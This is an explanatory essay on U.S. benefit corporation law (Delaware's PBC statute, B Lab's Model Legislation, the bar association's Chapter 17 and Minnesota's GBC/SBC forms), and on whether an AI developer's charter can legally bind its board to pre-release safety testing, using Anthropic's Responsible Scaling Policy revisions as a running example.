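# Specific public benefit statements in benefit corporation charters, and whether they can require safety conduct

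## What is a public benefit statement, and what would make it a constraint?

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose founding document commits it to a public benefit as well as to its shareholders. The public benefit statement is the part of that document where the founders name the benefit. Delaware calls its version the public benefit corporation, or PBC. The state's PBC law took effect on August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a note in an open legal casebook. Delaware's rules matter outside the state because a company can incorporate there and do business anywhere. Two-thirds of publicly traded American companies are incorporated there, according to an undated count in H2O's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*.

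Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a Delaware PBC. When it announced its governance structure, it said its public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity in the long term. Whether that statement commits Anthropic to testing models thoroughly and keeping dangerous ones off the market depends on the legal standing of a charter and on how courts treat the directors who work under it.

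### Charter, bylaws and policy

Founders create a Delaware company by filing a certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, with the state. Section 102 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires them to state the company's name, registered office, purpose and the shares it may issue. Most founders give the purpose as any lawful act or activity, which lets the company do nearly anything legal. Founders of a PBC must also name at least one specific public benefit in the purpose clause.

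A company's shareholders (called stockholders in the Delaware statute) elect a board of directors. The board manages the company or supervises the people who do. It hires and fires the chief executive and decides the long-term plans. Shareholders also vote on a few fundamental changes, but they ordinarily cannot order the board to release a product or hold one back.

The rules for all these people come in four layers, and where two conflict, the higher one prevails. State law is at the top. It allows founders to put almost any provision about running the company into the charter, as long as the provision doesn't contradict Delaware law. The charter comes next, followed by the bylaws, which deal mostly with procedure, such as how directors call a meeting. Section 109 allows no bylaw that is inconsistent with the charter. At the bottom are the policies that the board or the managers adopt,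 on anything from travel expenses to the testing of AI models.

Each layer is also harder to change than the one beneath it. A board can replace its own policy at its next meeting. Shareholders can amend the bylaws, and so can directors if the charter gives them the power, as most charters do according to H2O's *DGCL Sec. 109*. Amending the charter takes two steps under section 242 of the Delaware Code. The board first adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. This is stricter than requiring a majority of the votes cast, because an unvoted share in effect counts as a no. Directors can make a few minor changes without a shareholder vote, such as a new company name, but they cannot change the company's purpose this way.

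Neither the board nor the shareholders can rewrite the charter alone, because the board must propose any change and the shareholders must approve it. This gives some protection, but not much where one founder holds most of the votes and has friendly directors.

### What directors owe, and how closely courts look

Directors have fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage something on behalf of others. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide on the state's website, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company's best interests, ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The guide says loyalty starts with making sure that the company acts consistently with its charter. A director who knowingly has the company do what its charter forbids is therefore doing more than making a debatable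 choice of strategy.

Courts seldom ask whether a business decision was a good one. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and they leave the decision alone if they can attribute it to any rational business purpose. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption, for example with evidence that most of the directors had a personal stake in the outcome. If the shareholder succeeds, the directors must prove that the decision was entirely fair. Directors usually breach their duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, and a charter may free them from paying damages even then.

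Lawyers distinguish between what directors ought to do, the "standard of conduct", and the test a court applies afterwards, the "standard of review". Vice Chancellor Laster used these terms in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes. Founders can write a charter that changes the standard of conduct but barely affects the standard of review. The directors then have a new aim, but a judge has little more reason than before to overrule them on how they pursue it.

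### Why ordinary companies serve their shareholders

The Delaware courts' best-known ruling on the aim of an ordinary company is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, had two majority shareholders who did not want to earn more money from it and a minority shareholder, eBay, that did. The majority shareholders feared that eBay would take control after their deaths. Acting as directors, they adopted a "poison pill", a defensive device that in this case stopped eBay from selling its whole stake as a single block. They said it protected a public-service culture. The judge ruled that, having chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders ("The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that"), and he rescinded the poison pill.

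The ruling is narrower than that sentence suggests. Courts scrutinize a takeover defense more strictly than a normal business decision, and the two directors had been open about not seeking to maximize the company's economic value. In the same opinion, the judge accepted that a court applying the business judgment rule will not question a rational view that charitable gifts or higher wages eventually benefit shareholders. Boatright (2017), in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*, concluded that the law may even leave room for an ordinary company to pursue a social objective, though many other commentators have read the case as a decisive statement that an ordinary company may not do so.

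In *McRitchie*, a shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, argued that because most investors hold shares across the whole economy, Meta's directors should not enrich Meta in ways that damage those investors' other holdings. Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors serve the shareholders as investors in that one company. He gave the example of a factory that can choose between a cheap process that pollutes more and a costly one that pollutes less. With the cheap process, the owners keep all of the extra profit, while the surrounding community bears most of the damage. Laster thought regulation was the right remedy and that state corporate law was poorly suited to addressing such harm. But he added that founders who want directors to have different duties can write them into the charter.

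An ordinary board can still be careful. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a comment on the case, makes the point that directors have no duty to reduce harm to outsiders, but the business judgment rule gives them plenty of room to do it. The difficulty comes when caution clearly costs money and no one can honestly argue that shareholders will get it back.

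Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, the board of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors therefore do not need to present every sacrifice of profit as a long-term investment.

Anthropic argued for the public benefit corporation (PBC) form on the grounds that AI may create harms and benefits to third parties on an unprecedented scale, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and that the general public has no contract with the company through which to charge for them. It also acknowledged that PBC status gives directors "legal latitude" to consider such effects but gives the public no power over the directors, whom only shareholders can elect, remove or sue.

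### Why safety frameworks are easy to revise

The leading AI developers have made most of their safety promises in safety frameworks, not in their charters. These frameworks are published policies on which tests and safeguards apply to the developers' most capable models. Under company law, the frameworks belong to the bottom layer.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the longest public record. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, called it a "voluntary framework". The first version dates from September 2023, and the ninth, version 3.4, from July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Under the first version, the board had to approve any change after consulting an outside trust that elects some of the directors, according to the launch announcement quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*. The board was still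 free to change the policy, because the duty to consult did not give the trust a veto.

Many of the revisions were small. Anthropic (2026) reports on its updates page that in the first year it finished one round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the extra time avoids rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible, but the company was changing a deadline it had missed.

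Version 3.0, in February 2026, made a much deeper change. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic dropped that commitment and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI, a research organization, also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in force. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

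OpenAI has been revising too. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its models, Astra, came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the evidence it thinks developers should assemble before they continue a frontier training run. It said it expected the guidelines to evolve.

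Keeping such rules easy to change has advantages. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would still be informative three years later, and a company that had fixed its test list in its charter would have needed a shareholder vote to correct a mistake. Revision can also tighten a policy, as it did in April 2026 when Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers. But the people who can improve a policy quickly can weaken it just as quickly, and they are most likely to want to when a rival is ahead. A company that expects this pressure can put a rule in its charter, the only one of its own documents that its board cannot loosen alone.

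### Permission, a duty to weigh, and a required act

Putting a public benefit statement in the charter makes it harder to delete, but what it requires depends on its wording. Suppose an AI company has a new model ready. A rival will launch next week, and the company needs another month to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The charter might contain only a permission: *the directors may delay a release for safety reasons even where the delay reduces the value of the shares.* This would let directors wait openly, without having to argue that caution is profitable in the long run, but it would not stop them from launching. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy similarly makes explicit that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. This is much weaker than the promise to pause that the company had dropped five weeks earlier.

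A duty to weigh demands more of the board. Such a clause might read, *in deciding on a release, the directors shall balance the shareholders' financial interests against the reduction of catastrophic risk.* Directors who never discussed the risk would break this clause, but they would very probably comply if they discussed it, took advice and then launched the following week. Delaware's balancing requirement is of this type, and a safe harbor protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgment. Anthropic's word "latitude" describes the requirement as though it were only a permission, but the statute requires directors to balance.

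A conduct provision requires or forbids a stated act, for example: *the company shall not release a model until an independent laboratory has completed tests for biological-weapons risk and the board has received the results.* Releasing a model before then would breach the charter, regardless of how long the directors had deliberated or how good their reasons were. A judge could identify the breach without assessing AI risk, by checking whether the laboratory had completed the tests and the board had received the results.

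Actual clauses can be hard to classify. "The company shall conduct appropriate safety testing" is worded as a conduct provision, but if the directors decide what is appropriate, it works much like a duty to weigh. A clause can also be narrow without requiring specific conduct. "Reducing the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks" is far narrower than "the benefit of humanity", and an observer could more easily tell whether a board had taken it seriously. But it is still a goal, which a board could pursue in many ways or trade off against revenue.

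Anyone who wants a charter to guarantee safety measures faces two questions. The first is whether founders can legally bind the board with conduct provisions of this sort, given that the same Delaware statute puts the board in charge of managing the company. The second is whether a narrower statement of the public benefit brings a clause closer to requiring a particular act or only makes the goal easier to recognize.

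## What must a Delaware charter say about its specific public benefit?

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to "identify within its statement of business or purpose" one or more *specific* public benefits "to be promoted by the corporation". The word "specific" is Delaware's only requirement about how narrow the benefit must be. The charter's heading must also state that the company is a PBC. The Delaware General Assembly enacted both requirements in 2013, in *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, and has since changed only the numbering.

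### The requirements of section 362

The benefit must be stated in the charter's purpose clause, so a mission statement in a bylaw or on the company's website does not count. Founders can keep the usual language allowing any lawful act or activity, because section 361 applies the ordinary corporation law to PBCs except where the PBC sections differ. The benefit adds a goal without limiting the business, so a company that names safer AI as its benefit can still sell advertising or design chips.

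The statutory phrase "one or more" lets founders list several benefits, and the statutory section has no rule for ranking them. An AI company could name both faster medical research and the prevention of misuse. If a model is useful both to biologists and to someone making a weapon, the company's directors would have to weigh the two benefits against each other and against the shareholders' interests.

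The verb is mild. A company has to promote its benefit, and it can do that without achieving it.

As for "specific", the PBC sections contain no definition of the word. Section 362(b) defines only "public benefit", and it does so generously.

### Reducing harm as a public benefit

A public benefit is "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on at least one category of persons, entities, communities or interests. Effects on shareholders as shareholders do not count, so founders could not name a higher share price as the benefit. The statute lists eleven kinds of effect, from artistic and charitable to scientific and technological, but others can qualify because the list begins with "including, but not limited to". Delaware Business Blog's *Legislation is introduced to create Public Benefit Corporations* called the definition "very broad" when the bill appeared in April 2013.

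For AI safety, the most important words in Delaware's definition of "public benefit" are "(or reduction of negative effects)". They let a founder count making something bad rarer or less damaging as a public benefit, without having to present safety as something good that the company adds to the world.

A developer's aim of stopping its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon would fit the definition. It protects the general public, which is a category of persons. The effect is medical and technological, and even if a judge disagreed, the definition's list of effects is open-ended. Lowering the chance of an attack is an ordinary way of reducing harm, even if the attack might never happen, just as a vaccine maker reduces harm by lowering the chance of disease. The definition also covers harm that a company doesn't cause itself, so the developer could name the risks from other firms'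 models too.

The word "reduction" in section 362's definition implies a comparison, but the section sets no baseline. A developer that releases a risky model with some safeguards has reduced harm compared with releasing it without any, but increased harm compared with not releasing it. Founders who want harm measured against not releasing the model need to say so in the charter.

### Why the drafters required a specific benefit

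B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental performance, brought the idea of a benefit corporation to Delaware. Frederick Alexander, who chaired the state bar committee that recommends changes to the corporation law, recalls in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016) that the committee's first reaction was "far from positive". Its members thought laws and regulations were a better way to protect society and the environment. They also feared that duties to many groups would give boards too much discretion, which managers could abuse during a hostile takeover. Alexander went on to help draft the PBC statute and later joined B Lab.

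The governor and the secretary of state encouraged the committee to review the idea, and its members met entrepreneurs and investors who wanted the new form. According to Murray's *Social Enterprise Innovation* (2014), the work took eighteen months and the Court of Chancery took part. The form was intended for businesses that pursue a "triple bottom line" of people, planet and profits, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Considering Public Benefit Corporation Legislation*. Most other states had closely followed B Lab's template, but Delaware wrote its own version. The Delaware Business Blog identified the required specific purpose as a significant difference.

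Alexander offers the best available explanation for that difference, though his wording is surprisingly tentative for one of the drafters. He writes that the drafters "may have believed" that a duty to have a good effect on society and the environment in general was too broad to hold directors accountable. Directors would find it harder to avoid a benefit that the charter names. The bill's official synopsis, as quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Enacts Benefit Corporation Legislation*, describes the directors' duty as a "tripartite balancing requirement", which puts the specific benefit on the same level as the other two interests. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020) make the same argument about accountability in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note for lawyers. But they worked at Alexander's law firm and use nearly the same words, so they add little independent support.

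Still, the explanation fits the committee's worry about discretion. A board with a duty to everyone can defend almost any decision by pointing to somebody who gained from it. Suppose an AI company wants to launch a poorly tested model that would help millions of students. Under a general duty, the directors could justify the launch by citing the students. If the charter names reducing biological risk as a specific benefit, they also have to explain what they did about that risk, although they may still decide to launch.

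Alexander thinks a specific statement also helps directors, by ensuring that the company gets all the protections of the PBC law. He does not explain what could go wrong without one, but presumably a company that named nothing specific would not have met the conditions for being a PBC, and a shareholder suing it could argue that its directors had no safe harbor. Directors have good reason to want the safe harbor, because the Court of Chancery relied on it in July 2026 to dismiss a suit over a PBC's financing, as Greco and Guarnera report in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

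The 2013 act required PBCs, "without exception", to put "public benefit corporation" or an abbreviation in their names. Legislators have since allowed a PBC to leave the words out if it notifies the people who acquire its shares, or if its securities are publicly registered. Stock certificates must still note conspicuously that the company is a PBC, but an investor has to read the charter to find out which benefit it chose.

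Section 366 also requires the company to give shareholders a statement at least every two years. It must include the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. A specific benefit makes this statement more useful. A board that has to promote lower biological risk might report how often the company's models refuse dangerous requests, while one that has to promote the welfare of humanity could report user numbers. Either way, the board chooses the standards and need not publish the statement unless the charter or bylaws require it.

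### The general duty in Delaware law

Under Section 362, a PBC is also intended "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". The state used almost the same phrase when it announced the new form in Delaware News' *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013). Alexander calls this language "precatory", meaning that it expresses a wish without creating an obligation.

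The next sentence of the section creates the balancing requirement. Alexander treats the part about people the company materially affects as equivalent to the general public benefit in B Lab's template. Murray reports that B Lab celebrated Delaware's decision to include something like the general benefit, which California had deliberately left out of a similar form, the flexible purpose corporation.

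An AI company's directors must therefore weigh the interests of people whom its models could seriously harm, even if its charter names only an unrelated benefit such as better schooling. If the charter does name safety, Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo point out that this specific benefit has no priority over the more general obligation to everyone the company affects.

### What founders file, and who checks it

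*Certificate of Incorporation (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020) provides standard wording for the parts of a charter that make a company a public benefit corporation (PBC). An opening clause adopts the PBC rules and repeats the three interests that the board must balance. The next clause begins "As its specific purpose, the Corporation shall" and leaves a blank for the benefit. The form has no separate blanks for a deadline, a measure of success or a method, because the statute doesn't require them.

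The two lawyers also give examples from existing Delaware PBCs, which vary widely in how specific they are. One company's stated benefit is to "benefit international community development in developing countries". Another names access to safe donor milk for newborns, higher breastfeeding rates, the economic empowerment of women and related research. The first would cover many unrelated projects, while an outsider could use hospital data to check whether the company is advancing the second.

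A filing clerk can check whether the heading contains the right words and the purpose clause names a benefit. Whether that benefit is specific enough is a matter of judgment, and the PBC sections neither assign that judgment to an official nor provide a test for it. The founders and their lawyers are the people most likely to consider the question before filing.

Alexander tells founders to choose a specific public benefit that is narrower than a restatement of the general duty, but broad enough that they will not need to keep amending the charter. His example is a company that provides nutritious meals to schoolchildren. Its charter should name that goal but not the current method of providing the meals, which may change as the company grows. Two other lawyers, Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, give the same advice with the same example.

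Leaving out the means is sensible for a founder who wants room to adapt. A founder who wants to bind the company can name a particular safety test in the charter so that no one can drop it without an amendment. The advice to leave out the means is about convenience. Section 362 favors neither approach, and a charter does not break the law by including the means.

### Five versions of an AI safety benefit

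The table shows how a statement changes as founders add detail. "Test X" stands for any named test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Wording in the purpose clause | Does it meet section 362? | Benefit or instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| To benefit humanity | Doubtful | Benefit |
| To reduce the harm that advanced AI causes to the public | Yes | Benefit |
| To reduce the risk that AI models help people make biological weapons | Yes | Benefit |
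| To reduce the risk that AI models help people make biological weapons, by testing the company's models before release | Yes | Benefit with a method attached |
| To run Test X on every model before its release | Probably not on its own | Instruction |

"To benefit humanity" describes a positive effect on a category of persons, so it fits the definition of a public benefit, though it may not be specific. If the word "specific" excludes anything, it would most obviously exclude a benefit to everyone in every respect. The phrase also adds very little to the general duty that every PBC already has. But a judge would have no statutory test for rejecting it, and the benefit about developing countries is only somewhat narrower.

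If the charter names AI as the source of the harm, directors would struggle to argue that a popular new feature, in itself, reduces that harm. They would still have a lot of choice about which harms to address, from fraud to a pandemic. A company could put all its effort into detecting faked videos and honestly say that it was promoting its benefit, even if it paid little attention to weapons.

The wording about biological weapons removes that choice. As with nutritious school meals, the goal is definite but the method is left open. The developer might test its models, remove dangerous material from the training data or screen its customers, and it could replace any of these with a better method without amending the charter.

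Adding "by testing the company's models before release" to the benefit statement makes it ambiguous. Directors could read the phrase as describing how the company expects to pursue its goal, while a shareholder could read it as a promise to test every model. Even on the shareholder's reading, the directors decide which tests to run and what to do about a bad result. Founders who want a promise should state in a separate sentence what the company shall do and when.

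A benefit statement such as "to run Test X on every model before its release" is easy to check, but it describes a test rather than an effect on anyone. The company could run the test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway, complying fully without making anybody safer. A generous judge might infer a benefit from the obvious reason for testing, but founders would be unwise to rely on that. The company would also have to keep running Test X until it amended the charter, even after better tests existed.

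Founders can name lower biological risk as the benefit in the purpose clause and put the testing requirement in a separate charter provision, rather than wording the requirement as a benefit. Section 366 of the Delaware Code already allows a charter to add one kind of duty this way, by requiring the company to obtain periodic third-party certification of how it promotes the named benefit.

Section 362 requires little specificity and sets no upper limit on it. Once the founders have identified a benefit, the section allows them to add details such as a named test, a deadline or a laboratory, but whether those details can bind the board depends on the rest of Delaware's corporation law.

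## How does the model legislation combine a general benefit with specific ones?

Most states other than Delaware require every benefit corporation to pursue a general benefit, meaning some good for society and the environment as a whole, and let founders add a specific one. Maryland passed the first of these laws in 2010. According to Penn State's *Benefit Corporations*, a chapter of an open textbook on entrepreneurship law, well over thirty states now recognize benefit corporations, and the vast majority based their statutes on a template that B Lab promotes. Nevada, where the AI developer xAI filed its charter, is among them.

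### Two templates with one abbreviation

B Lab's template is the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation (the "Model Legislation"). William Clark drafted it with help from Elizabeth Babson, a colleague at the law firm Drinker Biddle. Clark and Babson (2013) report in *Delaware Embraces Doing Business in a Responsible and Sustainable Way* that by August 2013 it was the basis for most of the twenty existing state statutes.

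Many lawyers call this template the Model Benefit Corporation Act, which is easily confused with the American Bar Association's long-standing Model *Business* Corporation Act, a template for company law in general. Both names shorten to MBCA, and the bar association has since added its own benefit corporation chapter, Chapter 17. The two templates treat a named benefit differently, so a founder who hears that a state "follows the model act" needs to find out which one.

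Iowa enacted Chapter 17 in 2021 and kept its numbering, so it can be read conveniently in the Iowa Code. Under the definitions in the Iowa Legislature's *Application of subchapter* (2021), founders may include a "public benefit provision" in the charter stating that the company shall pursue one or more identified benefits. With or without this provision, the directors must act in a "responsible and sustainable manner". Delaware uses the same phrase as little more than an aspiration, but Iowa defines it. The directors must pursue, through the business, a positive effect on society and the environment that is material for a company of that size and type, and must consider the people the business affects.

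If the charter does name a benefit, the Iowa Legislature's *Duties of directors* (2021) provides that directors "shall act" in a manner that pursues it. This duty is firmer than Delaware's as written because it does not require directors to weigh the benefit against shareholders' financial interests, but the practical difference is probably small. Willard Boyd, a lawyer who summarized the new law in The Iowa Lawyer (2021), notes that under the bar association's official comment, the business judgment rule still protects directors when they reconcile competing interests. It would therefore be hard to sue a board for pursuing the named benefit slowly, although abandoning it would breach the board's duty.

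Under the same comment, as Boyd explains it, pursuing the named benefit may or may not be enough to meet the broad duty, depending on how material that benefit is to the company. An AI developer that named only free computing lessons for schools could run excellent lessons and still fall short of the broad duty, because its main effect on society would come from its models.

| Template or statute | Broad duty | Naming a specific benefit | What directors owe to the named benefit | Express provision for ranking interests |
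|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Balance the interests of people the company materially affects | Required | Balance it with the other interests | No |
| B Lab's Model Legislation | Create a general public benefit | Optional | Consider the company's ability to achieve it | Yes |
| Bar association's Chapter 17 | Act in a responsible and sustainable manner | Optional | Act in a manner that pursues it | No |

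### The general benefit and the outside standard

Under the Model Legislation, a company creates a general public benefit if its business and operations have a positive and material effect on society and the environment. A developer therefore could not satisfy the definition by selling a harmful product and giving the profits to charity. Because the definition covers society and the environment "taken as a whole", a company's good effects can make up for its bad ones.

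The model legislation requires companies to assess themselves against a third-party standard, so that they can't use whatever measure makes them look best. According to Murray, the standard must be comprehensive, independent, credible and transparent. The company chooses the standard, applies it and publishes an annual report on the results, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor or obtain a certificate. B Lab offers the most widely used standard for free. Its director of policy told Murray that the biggest problem with the Delaware law was that it didn't require a third-party standard.

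The definition has loosened over time. In the 2013 text Murray quotes, the company's impact was "assessed against a third-party standard". In the version Penn State quotes, the assessment only has to take into account the impacts the company reported against such a standard. A judge reading the later version could treat the standard's score as one piece of evidence among several.

A more basic weakness for AI safety is that organizations write such standards for businesses of every kind, and the standard has to cover a company's effects on its workforce, customers, community and environment. A standard that suits both a bakery and a software firm will probably cover wages and emissions in detail and hardly address whether a language model could help someone grow a pathogen. An AI developer could score well on it without having tested its models for this danger.

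Many companies have not produced the report. Penn State mentions early studies that found fewer than one in ten complied. Neither B Lab's template nor Delaware's statute sets an express penalty for not producing it. A few states have added fines or the loss of benefit corporation status.

### Adding a specific benefit

Section 201 of the Model Legislation allows the charter (which most states call the articles of incorporation) to identify one or more specific public benefits. It lists seven kinds, including serving low-income communities, protecting the environment, improving human health, and promoting the arts and sciences. The seventh is any other particular benefit to society or the environment, so the list excludes very little.

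Delaware's definition expressly counts a reduction of negative effects as a benefit. The Model Legislation's list has no such words, and most of its examples describe something good that a company provides. A developer that wanted to name lower biological risk would therefore rely on the list's final category, or perhaps on human health. Either should work, since a society less likely to suffer an attack is better off. But a careful founder would word the purpose as a benefit to the public, such as "protecting the public from biological weapons that AI models could help people make".

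Under section 201, naming a specific benefit does not limit the company's obligation to create the general one. Suppose the developer's protections against biological misuse are the best in the industry, but criminals use its voice-cloning product to defraud thousands of pensioners. The developer could not answer a complaint about the fraud by pointing out that its charter mentions only biology.

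The section also treats creating either kind of benefit as in the company's best interests. This protects directors from the argument that spending money on safety was disloyal to the business, which would be a problem for them in an ordinary company. They can treat making a safer model as part of the company's purpose.

The two systems overlap more in practice than in their texts. Penn State reports that some Delaware PBCs apparently copied B Lab's general benefit into their charters as their "specific" one. Those companies have the general duty twice and name no narrower benefit.

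### Seven interests and a way to rank them

Under section 301, directors must consider how any action, or failure to act, affects seven things:

1. the shareholders;
2. the workforce of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers;
3. the customers, as beneficiaries of the company's public benefit purposes;
4. the community and society;
5. the local and global environment;
6. the company's own short-term and long-term interests;
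7. the company's ability to accomplish its general benefit and any specific one.

The model legislation lists the specific benefit together with the general benefit, as the last of seven items that directors must consider. The order carries no legal weight, but the length of the list does affect a board's deliberations. Delaware lists only three interests, one of which is the specific benefit, and directors must balance them rather than just consider them. Some practitioners have asked whether "balance" means that each interest must receive at least some weight. Alexander thinks it probably does, but that the difference may hardly matter in practice, because Delaware's safe harbor protects nearly any honest balancing decision.

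Neither statute makes the public benefit the company's main purpose. Murray points out that both require directors to consider the interests of shareholders and others, without saying whose come first. The Model Legislation, however, lets founders set priorities in the charter. Its directors need not give any interest priority unless the charter says the company intends to give priority to certain interests related to its general or specific benefit.

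Founders of an AI company could use this provision by naming protection against biological weapons as a specific benefit and adding:

*In deciding whether to release an AI model, the Corporation intends to give protection of the public against biological weapons priority over revenue, whether the revenue would serve its shareholders or its own long-term interests.*

The final clause is there because directors can consider revenue as a benefit to shareholders or as a benefit to the company itself, which is the sixth item on the list. If the charter ranked safety only above the shareholders' interests, directors could still say that they launched for the company's good. They might believe it, since a company that runs out of money can't pay for safety research.

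In the earlier example, a board needs another month to test a model for biological-weapons risk while a rival prepares to launch next week. Without the priority clause, the directors could accept the safety team's conclusion that the month would make the model safer and still launch immediately to keep their customers. With the clause, they could not use lost revenue as the reason for launching. If the minutes recorded that they had, a shareholder could compare the minutes with the charter to show that the board had reversed the order of priority.

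The directors could still justify an early launch in several ways. They could decide, on reasonable advice, that another month of tests would add nothing. They could also argue that launching early serves safety, because a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones to influence how the industry behaves. Executives of AI companies sincerely make this argument, and a clause that ranks public protection first does little to rule it out. Founders who distrust it should tie the priority to the risk from the company's own model.

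The draft clause is also too strong if read literally. Withholding a model almost always carries less biological risk than releasing it, so a company that always put risk reduction first might never release anything. A judge would look for a more sensible reading, and the directors would propose one that suited them. A threshold would help, such as giving safety priority "where the directors find that release would materially increase the risk", but the directors would then decide whether a release met it.

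So the clause remains a duty to weigh interests, with the order of priority fixed in advance, and does not require a particular test. Courts are also unlikely to examine the directors' judgment closely. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a law journal article on benefit corporations, predicts that courts will review a board's balance between profit and public benefit under the same deferential business judgment rule that protects ordinary boards. The Model Legislation has its own version of the rule, which requires directors to believe rationally that they are serving the company. The priority clause makes a decision that departs from the fixed order harder to describe as rational, especially when the board admits the departure.

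States have changed the model legislation's wording when they adopted it, so founders need to check their own state's statute. New Mexico's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, refers to priority for the interests of "a particular person or group". Under that wording, a clause that prioritizes an abstract goal such as "safety" might fit less well than one that names the people at risk.

Delaware's statute has no equivalent provision. It doesn't mention charters that rank the three interests, and Clark and Babson observe that it doesn't prescribe how directors should balance them in any particular case. Founders could still try to add a ranking, using their general freedom to put provisions about running the company in the charter. They would argue that balancing allows unequal weights, and that shareholders who bought into a safety-first company knew the weights. An opponent would reply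 that a board required to put one interest first is no longer balancing, and that a charter can't override the statute. This reply is stronger if the ranking is absolute than if safety only receives extra weight. Murray found that Delaware generally leaves founders more room than the Model Legislation to write their own rules, but on this point the Model Legislation gives them clearer permission.

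### What the general duty adds, and what it costs

B Lab's supporters have good reason to insist on a general benefit, because a company with only a narrow goal can achieve it while doing damage elsewhere. An AI developer might screen every request about pathogens and publish impressive figures on its refusals, but run its data center on generators that pollute the air in the nearest town. If its charter and reports covered only biology, its record would look perfect. Under the Model Legislation, the directors have to consider the town, and the pollution counts against the company's overall impact.

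A general duty also covers dangers that the founders did not foresee. Founders worried about biological weapons might discover three years later that their models' most dangerous skill was breaking into computer systems. A specific benefit limited to biological weapons would not cover the new danger until the shareholders amended the charter, but a general duty would apply from the first day. This is a considerable advantage because AI developers regularly find out what a model can do only after training it.

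A board with a duty to everyone can defend almost any launch by pointing to somebody who gains from it. This drawback of a general benefit may have led Delaware's drafters to require a specific one. Section 301 strengthens the defense by requiring the board to consider customers and the community, including the students whom a poorly tested model would help. Because the general benefit is an overall impact, the board can weigh the students' gains against the biological risk and conclude that the launch does more good than harm.

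That calculation is especially likely to go wrong for rare disasters. The company can count its satisfied users every month, but a small chance of a catastrophe will not appear in its figures until the catastrophe happens. A developer could report a positive impact year after year while running a risk that no sensible outsider would accept. A good assessment would multiply the chance of an attack by the harm it would cause, but nobody knows the chance with any accuracy, and the directors who choose the estimate also want to launch.

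The priority provision is the Model Legislation's best remedy for this dilution. It lets founders keep the general duty for harms they haven't thought of, while preventing the board from sacrificing the benefit they care about most. But the provision is optional, and if a company names a safety benefit without giving it priority, the board can still weigh that benefit against everything else on the list.

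### Minnesota's two forms

Minnesota lets founders decide whether to take on the general duty. The *Minnesota Public Benefit Corporation Act* (2014) created two kinds of company. A general benefit corporation must pursue a "net material positive impact" on society, the environment and the well-being of present and future generations, and may add a specific benefit. A specific benefit corporation is required to pursue only the benefit named in its charter. Each company's name must include its type, either in full or abbreviated as GBC or SBC.

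Directors of a specific benefit corporation have far fewer mandatory considerations: the shareholders' financial interests and the company's ability to pursue its named benefit. They may, but need not, consider employees, customers and the community. If an AI company of this kind named reducing biological risk as its benefit, its directors would mainly have to weigh that benefit against shareholders' financial interests. They could still consider students waiting for a new model, but they could not claim that the statute required it. They could also ignore the town beside the data center.

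Reporting follows the same division. A general benefit corporation must describe its performance by reference to a third-party standard. A specific benefit corporation must describe how and to what extent it pursued its named benefit, and what hindered it. The second report is arguably more useful for a safety goal, because the company has to address that goal directly. Neither kind of company needs an audit. Both must file the report with the secretary of state, who must revoke the benefit status of a company that misses the deadline. The statute does not require the secretary to judge the report's quality.

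Minnesota's rule on priorities is stricter than the one in B Lab's Model Legislation. Directors of either kind of company may not give "regular, presumptive, or permanent priority" to the shareholders' financial interests, and the charter cannot change that. They may not give such priority to any other interest either, unless the charter identifies it as having priority. The Model Legislation leaves directors free to always put safety ahead of revenue, but Minnesota directors who did so regularly would be breaking the rule unless the charter gave safety priority.

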